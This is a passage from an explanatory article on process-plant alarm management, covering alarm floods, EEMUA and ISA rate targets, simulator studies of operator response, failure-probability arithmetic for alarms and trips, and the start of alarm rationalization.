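The flood lasts 50 minutes, from 09:20 to 10:10. It contains 70 alarms and peaks at 31 in one slot. It continues through the slots starting at 09:40 and 10:00, which have eight and five alarms, because a flood ends only when a slot has fewer than five.

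With a single threshold at ten, the analyst would have found two floods with a gap between them. An operator who has just received 45 alarms in 20 minutes probably spends that gap catching up, so the lower threshold reflects the workload more accurately. VanCamp still considers it equally acceptable to count only the slots with more than ten alarms. That gives three slots in this log, or 2.1% of a day, compared with five slots, or 3.5%, under EEMUA's rule.

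The position of the slots also affects the count. Suppose eight alarms arrive between 11:07 and 11:10 and eight more between 11:10 and 11:13. The operator has received 16 alarms in six minutes, but neither slot has more than ten, so no flood is recorded. A ten-minute window that slides along the log would count all 16 together and record a flood. Some software offers both methods. In Weatherford's *Alarm Flood Report*, for example, the user chooses a fixed or sliding window and sets its length and the flood threshold. Two plants can compare their flood percentages only if they used the same settings.

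### Why averages mislead

A day can meet the targets for both average alarm rate and time in flood, yet include ten minutes in which an alarm arrives every six seconds on average. If an operator receives 100 alarms in that ten-minute slot and 44 scattered thinly through the rest of the day, the total is 144, or six an hour, which is exactly the target average. Only one of the day's 144 slots is in flood, or 0.7%, which is within the 1% target.

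The day misses two other targets. Its peak was 100 alarms in ten minutes instead of ten, and one hour in 24, or 4.2%, contained more than 30 alarms. Measured over a month, the same pattern could meet the second target. If the operator had 44 scattered alarms every day and seven bursts of 100 alarms in ten minutes over 30 days, only seven of the month's 720 hours, or just under 1%, would contain more than 30 alarms. The average would be about half an alarm per ten minutes. Of all the targets for alarm rates, the month would miss only those for the peak.

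Real records look similar, though less tidy. VanCamp shows 26 days of data from a system that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the site's action limit of 18, so a manager reading only the average might have let it pass. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. Those three rates mean that floods took up about 9% of the time, or a little over two hours a day, and contained more than half of all the alarms. Toledo's monthly averages also hid its worst hours.

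The ISA and IEC limit on peak rate, ten alarms in ten minutes, is also the threshold for a flood, so it doesn't separate small floods from large ones. A ten-minute slot with 11 alarms fails just as one with 281 does. EEMUA's guidance for the ten minutes after a major upset, which Honeywell reproduces, does separate them. Fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, though perhaps not if several need a complex response. From 20 to 100 is hard to cope with. More than 100 is "definitely excessive" and very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system. According to Siemens, the operators at Milford Haven did abandon theirs, as "being more of a hindrance than a help".

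A flood's length matters as well as its peak. Ninety-six alarms could all arrive in one 10-minute slot, or they could arrive as 12 in each of eight slots. A site that tracked only peaks would rank the second flood as minor, because its peak is an eighth as high and barely exceeds the threshold. But that flood lasts 80 minutes, and the operator never gets a quiet spell to work out the cause.

Most reporting software provides the peak, length and total for each flood, according to Honeywell, but someone still has to read the alarms. A flood of 70 alarms could be one faulty sensor setting off the same alarm repeatedly or 70 separate messages about a failing compressor, and the numbers are the same for both. The person reading them needs to find out which alarm came first, which sources repeated, whether the alarm that called for action was visible among the others, and how long the operator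 took to act on it.

### What chance alone would produce

Busy slots would occur now and then even if alarms had nothing to do with each other. They would almost never amount to floods. If alarms arrive independently at a steady average of one per slot, the number in a slot follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* alarms is

*P*(*k*) = e⁻¹ / *k*!

where *k*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Adding this up for 11 alarms and above gives

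*P*(more than 10) = e⁻¹ × (1/11! + 1/12! + 1/13! + …) ≈ 0.00000001

or about one in 100 million. A year has 52,560 slots, so an operator position would have a flood about once every 1,900 years. If the average doubles to two per slot, the highest manageable rate, the chance rises to about one in 120,000. That is still only one flood every two years or so. Toledo's console had about eight such slots in January 2022 alone, at an average of slightly less than one alarm per slot.

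Real floods therefore come from common causes, where one event or condition sets off many alarms. VanCamp gives the example of a pump that stops unexpectedly. The operator gets an alarm for the pump, another for low flow at its outlet and a third for low discharge pressure, all caused by the same fault. When one piece of equipment shuts down, the automatic actions that follow can set off more alarms elsewhere. When a unit changes from running to standby, alarms meant for normal running may go off because nobody has adapted them to the new state. A single chattering alarm is also enough to cause a flood, since three activations a minute make 30 in a ten-minute slot.

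The calculation also assumes a constant alarm rate, which no plant has. Startups and storms make every alarm more likely at the same time, and this additional common cause strengthens the conclusion.

A plant can therefore bring its average alarm rate down to the target and still have floods, because the two problems have largely different causes. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group that grew out of a Honeywell customer board, compared 37 operator consoles with EEMUA's targets. According to Guy's summary, about a third met the target for normal running, but only two came close to the target of no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset. The consortium had supplied data for the first edition of the EEMUA guide, so it had little reason to make the targets look unattainable. It concluded that there was no single fix, and that meeting the upset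 target would require alarms that adapt to the state of the plant.

Almost no plant in that sample met the upset target, so a regulator could hardly treat missing it as negligence. But the target reflects what a person can handle, and that limit doesn't change just because most plants exceed it.

### EEMUA's performance levels

EEMUA sorts alarm systems into four levels. Guy matches them to the guide's ratings for the average rate, and Honeywell gives the rates:

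| Level | Rating of the average | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | Very likely to be unacceptable | More than 10 |
| Reactive | Likely to be over-demanding | 5 |
| Stable | Manageable | 2 |
| Robust | Very likely to be acceptable | Fewer than 1 |

EEMUA's chart, which ABB reproduces, determines a system's level from its average alarm rate, its maximum rate and the percentage of time it spends outside the target. The invented day with 100 alarms in one slot would have an average close to the "robust" level, but its peak would be far too high. The guide also describes a robust system as reliable in every mode of operation, including upsets, with operators who trust it and have time to read and understand every alarm.

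EEMUA wants the alarm rate to be above the target for normal running less than 10% of the time, which is a stricter test than it first appears. Suppose a 10-minute slot counts as above target when it has two or more alarms. If alarms arrived independently at an average of one per slot, about 26% of slots would have two or more. To get that below 10%, the average would have to fall to about one alarm every 19 minutes. A plant that only just meets the target average will therefore probably fail the percentage-of-time test.

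ABB reports that most of the systems its consultants see are reactive at best and often overloaded. Plants that call in alarm consultants presumably have worse alarms than most, so this probably overstates the problem, though the results from the 37 consoles are also concerning.

A level is useful for showing managers whether a system has improved and for choosing where to start. For an existing plant that is close to its targets, the IChemE Safety Centre advises fixing a few "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It recommends a full rationalization if that doesn't bring the rates down.

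### Better numbers without a better alarm system

Someone under pressure to meet a target can often lower the measured alarm rate more easily than they can fix the alarms. Some of the methods also have legitimate uses, which makes their misuse hard to spot.

Guy considers it reasonable to leave a bad actor out of the average if it produces at least 10% of the alarms, because this makes the underlying trend easier to see. Suppose an operator position receives 288 alarms a day, the highest manageable rate, and 150 of them come from one faulty level switch. Without the switch, the average falls to 138 a day, just inside the target. An engineer needs that figure to judge the rest of the system. But the operator still hears all 288 alarms, so the report should give both numbers until someone repairs the switch.

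Averaging across operators has a similar effect. If three operator positions receive 15, two and one alarms an hour, the site averages six and appears on target, even though one operator is above the manageable limit. The standards therefore count alarms per console. Long quiet periods can also lower the average enough to hide a bad week, especially if the report includes days when the unit was shut down.

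Standing alarms are easy to undercount. VanCamp points out that a log records when an alarm starts and when it clears, but not when it becomes a day old. If an alarm came on before the reporting period and is still active at the end, the log for that period has no entry for it. The longest-standing alarms are therefore the most likely to be missed. Sampling the list of active alarms on the operator's screen avoids this, but plants that use different methods can't safely compare their totals.

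When an operator deliberately suppresses a standing alarm, for example by shelving it, the count falls but the cause remains. VanCamp therefore recommends reviewing suppressed alarms together with standing ones. The targets for shelved alarms and unauthorised suppressions also help, because an alarm that disappears from one count should appear in another.

Other changes can't be detected with any of these measures. In the filling tank described earlier, an engineer could move the high-level alarm from 85% to 92%. It would go off less often, but the operator would have three minutes before the trip instead of ten. Since the level takes two minutes to turn around, that leaves only one minute to notice the alarm and act. An engineer could also relabel alarms as prompts that make the same noise, or combine 20 alarms into a single "equipment fault" message that makes the operator search through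 several screens. Each of these changes would lower the alarm rate but leave the operator no better off, or worse off.

According to Guy, ISA itself cautions that averages can mislead and that alarm rates alone don't show whether a system is acceptable. EEMUA's guide includes a questionnaire that asks operators what they think of their alarms. Guy notes that a system can look substandard in the data while its operators report few problems. The targets may be too strict for that plant, or the operators may have grown used to working through alarms, as they had at Longford. The only way to tell is to check what the operators did when an alarm mattered.

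## How reliably operators respond to alarms

Most of what researchers know about operators' responses comes from simulators, because real emergencies are rare and can't be repeated. The experiments are small. The largest recent one had 92 participants, mostly students, and another had 11, though all were working operators. Together with a 1990s survey of British plants, these studies support the target for upsets better than they support the targets for normal running.

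### The HSE survey

In the 1990s HSE hired Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson to find out how chemical plants and power stations managed their alarms. They presented the unfinished work in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997), and HSE published the full study as Contract Research Report 166/1998. Campbell Brown took notes on the presentation for colleagues at BP. According to those notes, *Synopsis* (1997), the pair had visited four refineries, five chemical plants, three power stations, a pharmaceutical plant, a gas terminal and three head-office engineering departments. They also sent out questionnaires.

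At some sites, alarms averaged more than one every two minutes, over five times the target EEMUA set in 1999. Alarm floods followed plant upsets. Many alarms were repeats, came from out-of-service equipment or had little bearing on how the plant was running, and operators sometimes accepted them "blindly". Bransby estimated that each site might be losing as much as £1 million a year through incidents that a better alarm system could have prevented. According to Human Factors 101, the final report's conclusion was that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable.

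Later authors disagree about the overall average. Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) puts it at about five alarms per ten minutes, a rate that Campbell Brown mentions only for the worse sites. Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015) gives an industry average of two to four, citing the survey and EEMUA's guide. All these figures are well above one alarm in ten minutes.

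EEMUA based much of its guide on Bransby and Jenkinson's survey, which recorded the alarm rates that plants happened to have. The survey could not have shown the rate at which operators start to miss alarms, because finding that requires someone to vary the rate.

The survey produced a questionnaire that asked operators to classify each alarm as it arrived, as requiring action, requiring a check, noted, of little use, or a nuisance. Bransby and Jenkinson turned the answers into a score, using weights they admitted were "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA adopted the questionnaire in 1999 and suggested a target score below 2.0, warning that the value came from experience. The 2013 edition still included the target but not the warning.

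Atkinson, a consultant at ABB, tested the questionnaire on qualified operators with at least three years' experience. In one simulated exercise, 13 of them judged the same 28 alarms. They all agreed that one alarm required action. For another, two operators chose action, three chose a check, three only noted it and five found it of little use. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, the group scored 0.175. Six operators in a second exercise scored 0.196. Researchers usually look for 0.8, or 0.67 for a tentative conclusion.

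Loose wording may explain part of this, since two operators can do the same thing and describe it differently. The result still gives reason to doubt that trained operators will read an alarm in the same way.

### How long an alarm takes

In 2004, Reising, Downs and Bayn tried to work out how many alarms a person could handle after an upset. Their study, which Reising and Montgomery summarise, used video recordings of operators dealing with upsets in realistic simulator training. The researchers sorted the operators' behaviour into types, counted how often each occurred and timed it. Weighting the times by frequency gave an average of about 49 seconds per alarm.

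An invented breakdown shows how such an average works. Suppose half of the alarms need only a ten-second look, 30% need a one-minute check and 20% need 130 seconds of adjustment. The expected time is then

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 130 = 49 seconds

If every alarm in an upset needed adjustment, the same operator would take 130 seconds per alarm and could handle fewer than half as many.

Earlier research on mental workload suggests that people should not be busy more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or just under ten alarms in ten minutes. This is almost exactly EEMUA's limit for the first ten minutes after an upset. A second modelling analysis by the same researchers also supported that limit.

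The match is not strong evidence, because it depends on the workload assumed. At 60% workload the answer would be seven alarms, and at 100% it would be 12. The researchers were also not fully independent of EEMUA, since they worked for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which had supplied data for EEMUA's first edition. But they did watch operators at work, and they reached a number close to ten by a different method.

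### Experiments that vary the alarm rate

The Center for Operator Performance, an American group of plant owners and automation suppliers, commissioned a more direct test from Louisiana State University, which raised the alarm rate on a pipeline simulator to see when people slowed down.

For the first experiment in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) had 39 student volunteers each work through ten scenarios that combined five alarm rates with two displays. One display listed alarms in order of arrival and the other grouped them by priority. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by two people involved in the research, reports no difference in response time at one, two, five or ten alarms per ten minutes. At 20, responses were significantly slower, though less so with the grouped display. The students put high-priority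 alarms first and neglected low-priority ones.

Based on this experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Harvey, Uhack and Bégat, 2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute. That is a sensible reading, but the experiment included no rates between ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes. Ten was the highest tested rate at which the students showed no slowing, and they might have coped equally well with 14.

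Students are also a poor stand-in for operators, and each scenario lasted only ten minutes. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) therefore tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators in hour-long runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. According to Chemical Processing, the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. If they spent the whole 26 seconds working on each alarm, 30 alarms would take 13 minutes, so we would expect a queue.

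The operators also repeated part of the students' experiment. At ten alarms per ten minutes the two groups did about equally well, but at 20 the operators were about twice as fast. Experience seems to matter mainly when alarms come quickly, so a manager who watches a new operator on a quiet day learns little about how they will perform in an upset.

The experiments are hard to compare because the students received equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, while the operators received the mix that EEMUA and ISA suggest, with only 5% high priority. An operator who received 30 alarms in ten minutes therefore saw one or two high-priority alarms, fewer than the three or so that a student saw when receiving ten alarms in the same time. Part of the operators' apparent advantage over the published targets may come from easier alarms.

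Nobody in either experiment had other work to do. In a real control room, the operator also talks to field staff, adjusts the process and fills in records, and all of this work increases during an upset. The magazine article acknowledges this and describes its results as an upper limit, but still describes the EEMUA and ISA targets as conservative.

These studies imply very different capacities, even if all of them assume the same 80% workload:

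| Source of the time | Time per alarm | Alarms per ten minutes at 80% workload |
|---|---|---|
| IChemE Safety Centre's expectation, including the start of recovery | 10 minutes | 0.8 |
| Model by Reising and colleagues, from upset training | 49 seconds | 10 |
| Louisiana operators at the highest rate | 26 seconds | 18 |
| Louisiana operators at the lowest rate | 19 seconds | 25 |

The thirtyfold spread arises largely because the sources define dealing with an alarm differently. The simulator times probably cover little more than recognising the problem and taking the right action, and leave out the recovery.

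Alarms themselves differ just as much. An article in Chemical Engineering compares an alarm for a high tank level with one for a pump that has stopped when it should be running. An operator responds to the pump alarm by restarting the pump or starting the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. The tank alarm requires a diagnosis first, so an operator might handle only a few like it in an hour.

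### Whether fewer alarms improve the outcome

A fast response is useful only if it makes the plant safer, and two simulator studies have looked at outcomes as well as speed. The first, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2022), studied 11 qualified operators. They were from an ethylene plant in Canada, according to *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (*Chemical Processing*, 2021), an earlier account by members of the research team.

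In each scenario, a refrigeration compressor stopped and the operator had to isolate part of the plant. One valve then failed to close although the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to find it. This sequence produced about 250 alarms with the original alarm design and about five with alarms that adapted to the state of the plant. The researchers also tested an automation program that carried out most of the routine steps and reduced the operator's moves from about 120 to eight. The full study included a third alarm design and six scenarios, but the magazine account covers four of those scenarios.

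The operators reported a much lower workload with the adaptive alarms, but the amount of gas sent to the flare stayed about the same. The automation program reduced both workload and flaring. The researchers added up the flaring from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so a quicker diagnosis would probably have lowered the total.

The published study's abstract gives a more positive impression, stating that alarm design and automation both significantly affected "operator workload and performance". The two accounts may be compatible, because the statistical test combined workload and flaring, and a large enough effect on workload could make the combined result significant.

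Removing 98% of the alarms made surprisingly little difference to the outcome, but the set-up may partly explain this. The operators knew in advance that a valve would fail. In a real upset they wouldn't know to look for one, and a long list of alarms could do more harm. With only 11 operators, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from removing alarms.

The other study, *Managing the unexpected* (2025), found clearer benefits. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group received every alarm, and a second had a rationalized system that filtered out the less critical ones. Two other groups had on-screen procedures as well, and one of those also had an AI system that offered advice.

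In the hardest scenario, a cooling system failure set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator could be expected to fix the fault. The second group made significantly fewer errors than the first (*p* = 0.034) and kept the temperature under control for longer. In the two scenarios without a flood, error rates did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that better alarms help most during a flood. But the comparison involved 31 statistical tests, and one or two would look significant by chance. The first group also did better on one measure, the accuracy of the cooling adjustment.

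Amazu and colleagues also wanted to predict an operator's failure while there was still time to help. Eye trackers and brain sensors can reveal an overloaded operator, but few people would want to wear them for a whole shift. The researchers therefore used only what a control system already records, such as how soon the operator acted, how many screens they opened, and how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged. One of their models, a logistic regression, estimates the probability of an error as

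*P*(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Each *x* is a recorded behaviour, and each *b* is a weight fitted to past runs. A second model, a Bayesian network, allows for links between the behaviours and can work with missing data. The researchers report that some of the behaviours predicted the outcome.

Predicting operators' errors is difficult partly because acknowledgements are hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that an operator has missed the critical one. Yet in the flood, the group with rationalized alarms acknowledged more of them and made fewer errors. A model trained with one alarm design could therefore misjudge operators who use another. Earlier results are also modest. Amazu and colleagues cite a study that used similar data to classify operators' workload, which is easier than predicting errors, and was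 61% accurate for crews and about 72% accurate for single operators.

### The evidence for one, two and ten

No study has found a threshold at one or two alarms per ten minutes. The only experiment to test those rates found no difference in response time between one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes. The figures for normal running are therefore based on expert judgement.

The figure of ten alarms has better support, because the 2004 model points to about ten and the students slowed down somewhere between ten and 20. Working operators kept up until somewhere between 25 and 30, but their alarms were mostly minor and they had nothing else to do. The evidence suggests that performance declines gradually, from a point that depends on the person, the alarms and the other work.

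At the same 1997 meeting, Jenkinson presented a survey of nuclear plants, from which Campbell Brown recorded typical targets of 24 alarms a day and a peak of six a minute. The daily average is a sixth of EEMUA's 144, and the peak is six times EEMUA's limit. The two sets of numbers would probably not differ in opposite directions if either came from a measured human limit.

There is still a good case for keeping round numbers, because most plants miss the upset target by so much that its exact value makes no difference. Of the 37 consoles in Reising and Montgomery's study, 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Those consoles would have failed with a limit of 10, 20 or 30, and probably would have needed the same repairs.

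Low targets also leave a margin for conditions the experiments didn't test. A rate that doesn't slow operators over ten minutes could still exhaust them over a shift, since ten alarms every ten minutes adds up to 720 in 12 hours. Nobody has tested operators at that rate for a full shift. If the target is too strict, the plant spends money removing alarms that its operators could have handled, but if it is too loose, operators may get more alarms than they can handle during an accident.

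A single number doesn't account for differences between plants. Members of the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium complained that EEMUA gives its targets without specifying the unit's size, its complexity or how much of it runs automatically. A site that has timed its own operators responding to its own alarms has a better basis for a limit than any published figure. Without that data, one and ten are reasonable defaults, provided that nobody mistakes them for measurements, as people did with the questionnaire's score.

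### The tenfold limit

Companies that handle dangerous substances have to estimate how often a major accident could happen, and they often count an operator's response to an alarm as one of the protections against it. Engineers describe each protection by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. If operators fail to act correctly on one alarm in ten, they fail to stop one dangerous event in ten, so the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten.

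HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for assessing the safety reports of hazardous sites, gives 0.1 as the typical assumption for an operator's probability of failure in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular reviews of all three, may reduce this to 0.01, but no lower.

If a company claims that an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, HSE, in its guidance for inspectors, treats the alarm as part of a safety instrumented system, the category that also covers automatic trips, and expects the company to manage it to the same standard. Tenfold is therefore the most a company can practically claim for an ordinary alarm.

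The 10% limit on failures covers the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and the valve or pump that the operator uses. If the sensor and alarm together fail on 2% of demands and the valve fails on another 2%, about 6% is left for the operator. A company that assigns the full 10% to the operator overstates the reliability of the whole chain, because it leaves out equipment failures.

The 0.1 figure is an assumption, and Atkinson complains that safety analyses often use it "without any real justification". HSE's guidance for inspectors does not specify how reliable to assume an operator is, and it warns that formal methods for estimating human error need expert users and are prone to mistakes.

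Testing the figure takes more trials than most plants will ever have. If operators fail one time in ten, they will get through 20 independent trials without a failure about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1, and 299 to be as confident that it is no higher than 0.01. At one real demand a year, 29 successes would take 29 years. Simulator drills are quicker, but operators in a drill know that something is about to go wrong.

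For these reasons HSE and EEMUA put more emphasis on conditions that a company can check. HSE expects every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time to carry it out. For safety-related alarms, EEMUA's guide adds further conditions, which HSE's *Control systems* lists:

- The alarm is independent of the process control system, unless that system also meets the requirements for safety.
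- The operator has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and has trained in it.
- The alarm looks different from the others, has the highest priority and stays in view for as long as it is active.
- The company states how much work it expects the operator to handle and how well, and verifies both.

EEMUA wrote this list for alarms with a formal safety role, but even a claim of tenfold risk reduction makes little sense unless the alarm meets most of it, because an operator who has no defined action or too little time will fail far more often than one time in ten.

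In *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) point out that software for measuring alarm rates gives little insight into how an operator responds to a particular alarm. A site that relies on such software alone may have "little more than assumption" as grounds for trusting its operators in a serious upset. They propose checking each critical alarm against 35 statements drawn from EEMUA's guide, ranging from whether the operator can perceive the alarm to whether they can carry out the response. Checking an alarm takes about 15 minutes, so a site with 40 critical alarms would need about ten hours. All three researchers work for the consultancy that developed the method, but ten hours is little time to spend checking what a site would otherwise assume.

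### What a flood does to the conditions

When alarms pile up, operators first run out of time. In the opening example of the filling tank, the operator had eight minutes to notice the high-level alarm and throttle the inlet. If ten other alarms are already waiting and each takes 49 seconds, handling them takes just over eight minutes, and the operator reaches the tank too late. The alarm setpoint is correct and the response is in the procedure, but the time allowed was calculated for an operator with nothing else to do.

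Giving the tank's alarm a high priority would let the operator deal with it first. Both students and operators protected their important alarms this way in the Louisiana experiments. This works only while high-priority alarms are rare, which they weren't at Milford Haven. Even then it isn't certain to work, since Toledo's operators were slow to act on the fuel gas drum's high-priority alarm.

A flood also makes it harder to choose the right action. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) describes attention tunnelling, in which an operator concentrates so hard on one problem that they ignore alarms from elsewhere. It also warns that operators can misread alarms because they misunderstand what the plant is doing. Training prepares people for a single alarm with a known cause, but in a flood they often still have to find the cause.

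*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton and colleagues, describes a theory that each false alarm shifts an operator's expectations, until the operator's first thought on hearing a new alarm is that it is false too. If the theory is right, operators who have had many nuisance alarms enter an upset already inclined to dismiss the first warning.

Alarm floods also make alarms less independent of each other, which can cause the largest error in a safety calculation. Suppose an analysis counts two alarms, each with a failure probability of 0.1, as protection against the same overflow, and multiplies them to get 0.01. That figure is too low because the same operator answers both alarms. An operator who misses the first because 50 other alarms are on the screen will probably miss the second too, so the true figure is much closer to 0.1 and may be higher during a severe flood.

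### Comparing an operator with an automatic trip

An automatic trip consists of a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch that acts when the reading crosses that limit. HSE advises that trips be sufficiently independent of the control system and not normally reset themselves. A trip acts without an operator having to diagnose the fault or work through a queue of alarms. But it can fail unnoticed, so its reliability depends on regular tests.

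The probability that a trip fails when needed is, by a standard approximation, the rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. If a trip develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, it fails about 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1% of the times it is needed. If they test it every five years, it fails about 5% of the time. Testing also carries risks, such as leaving a test lever unsecured, as happened at Buncefield.

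Now suppose the pump that empties the filling tank stops once every ten years. The level rises, and the tank overflows unless someone throttles the inlet or a trip closes it. The figures are invented, apart from the typical 0.1 for an operator:

| Protection | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 years |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 100 years |
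| Automatic trip | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Both, fully independent | 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| Both, sharing one level gauge | 0.0055 | About 1,800 years |

The last row assumes that the trip's level gauge causes half of its failures. If the alarm uses the same gauge, these failures disable both protections and add 0.005 to the combined probability. The operator can help only with the remaining trip failures, which contribute 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. Adding an operator then reduces overflows by less than half, compared with tenfold if the alarm had its own gauge.

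A flood changes the operator's row. Assume that an operator in a flood fails half the time, and that the console is in flood for 1% of the month, the most that ISA's target allows. Averaged over time, the probability of failure is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.104

which looks harmless. But pumps don't stop at random moments. If half of the stoppages come from power dips that upset the whole unit and set off a flood, the average over the occasions that matter is

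0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

and the tank overflows every 33 years instead of every 100. The alarm now reduces the risk by a factor of about three. The trip still fails on 1% of demands, provided the power dip doesn't disable it as well. With a separate gauge for each, the operator and the trip together would allow an overflow about every 3,300 years.

This arithmetic is behind HSE's advice after Milford Haven that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response. The operator is still useful. Without one, the trip would have to act every ten years, each time stopping the flow and perhaps upsetting the units upstream. An operator who responds nine times out of ten reduces that to once a century, and HSE describes the normal role of an alarm system as keeping the safety systems from having to act. A trip also covers only the conditions its designers foresaw. In 2019, Toledo's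 refinery had no automatic device to stop naphtha from reaching the fuel gas drum through the bypass, and operators traced the naphtha to the right valve and closed the valve themselves.

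## Deciding which alarms should exist and how urgent each is

Operators can respond reliably only to alarms that have a defined action and leave enough time to take it. In rationalization, a team checks whether each alarm meets both conditions, decides when it should go off and how urgent it is, and records the reasons. A large refinery may have many thousands of alarms, so much of the difficulty is in treating similar ones alike.

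### Writing the alarm philosophy

The rules have to come first, because a team that improvises them will judge identical pumps differently from one month to the next. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, plants without an alarm philosophy tend to have inconsistent equipment names and priorities, and one fault produces several alarms of similar rank, some for its cause and some for its effects.

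A useful alarm philosophy is specific enough to settle disagreements. *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), guidance from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which then regulated Norway's offshore industry, recommends no more than four priorities in any plant. It also recommends written rules for assigning priorities, with the reasons, and that only specially authorised staff be able to change a priority.

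At the Solvay Novecare chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, a team spent one day on training and two on a workshop to write the plant's alarm philosophy, according to Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, three of the company's engineers. The team took its consequence scale from the company's existing risk documents, which cover harm to people, the environment, equipment, quality and productivity. An overflow is therefore rated equally serious in a hazard study and in an alarm review.

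Before starting on the full list, the team should try the rules on a few representative alarms, as the engineering consultancy E2G advises in *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*. If the rules rank a low ink level in a label printer above a gas leak, the team can then correct them before working through 5,000 alarms. The philosophy can also include shortcuts. E2G's example is a rule that gives the highest priority to every alarm for a condition immediately dangerous to life or health, so the team doesn't have to debate each gas detector.

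### Assembling the team and the list

*Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, describes a team of at least three people: an experienced operator, an engineer who knows the alarm system, and a process safety specialist. The IChemE Safety Centre adds a facilitator to run the meetings. At Solvay, operators from every shift took part. Senior operators knew which alarms were redundant and which came first in a familiar upset, and junior operators learned what the alarms meant.

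However, operators' judgement alone is not enough to decide which alarms to keep. One organisation that the Energy Institute consulted had removed or downgraded several alarms on the advice of experienced operators. A later risk assessment found that the site was relying on some of them to protect against accidents, and the organisation had to restore them. The operators may well have been right that they rarely needed those alarms, but an alarm that guards against a rare accident will look useless to almost everyone who works with it.

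The team also needs a complete list of possible alarms. For a new plant, engineers compile it from hazard studies, design drawings and operating procedures. For an existing plant, they can export it from the control system, although the export seldom explains why each alarm is there. The list is often long because many control systems offer five or more alarms on each measurement, such as high, very high, low, very low and changing too fast. *Avoid the Domino Effect*, a Chemical Processing article by two members of ISA's alarm committee, one of whom works for exida, attributes much alarm overload to engineers who switch on all the alarms for a measurement when one would do.

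Compiling the list of alarms can take a lot of work. An expansion of Kuwait's Mina Abdullah refinery, completed in 2022, added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for the company that owns the refinery, report that contractors delivered their alarm lists as spreadsheets in different formats, and that the lists didn't match what was in the control system. The company had to write its own software to merge the lists and find the differences before a team could start reviewing them.

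### Four questions for every alarm

For each alarm on the list, the team asks:

1. What is wrong when this alarm goes off?
2. What can the operator do about it?
3. What happens if nobody acts?
4. How long does the operator have?

Asking what is wrong when an alarm goes off reveals alarms for normal conditions. The Energy Institute gives the example of a low-temperature alarm on a process column, set at 12 °C. The instrument was in an exposed place, so the alarm went off on cold days, and the operating procedure called for running the column below 12 °C. Staff often disabled the alarm, and on cold days it did nothing for safety. The same question reveals duplicates, such as the low-flow alarm that goes off after a pump stops.

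Guidance differs slightly on what counts as an operator response. Adjusting a valve clearly does, and so does calling a field operator or a technician. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate also accepts a purely mental response, in which the operator only takes in the information. The Energy Institute warns against removing an alarm just because it has no physical response, since it may help operators make better decisions as an upset develops. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, because almost any message could help someone understand something. A team can limit it by asking what the operator would do differently after seeing the alarm, and moving the message to a log or display if nobody can answer.

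When a team judges what would happen if nobody responded to an alarm, its answer depends on which other protections it assumes will work. The filling tank from the opening example has a high-level alarm at 85% and an automatic trip at 95%. If the operator misses the alarm and the trip works, the plant loses some production. If the trip fails too, the tank overflows. Both answers are defensible, so the alarm philosophy has to specify which one to use. A team that always assumes the trip will fail will treat nearly every alarm that precedes a trip as a potential disaster.

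The time available has to cover everything that happens between the alarm and the moment when damage becomes unavoidable. It also determines where to set the alarm.

### Setting the alarm level

For a tank that is filling, the calculation is:

latest useful alarm level = overflow level − (rate of rise × time needed to stop the flow)

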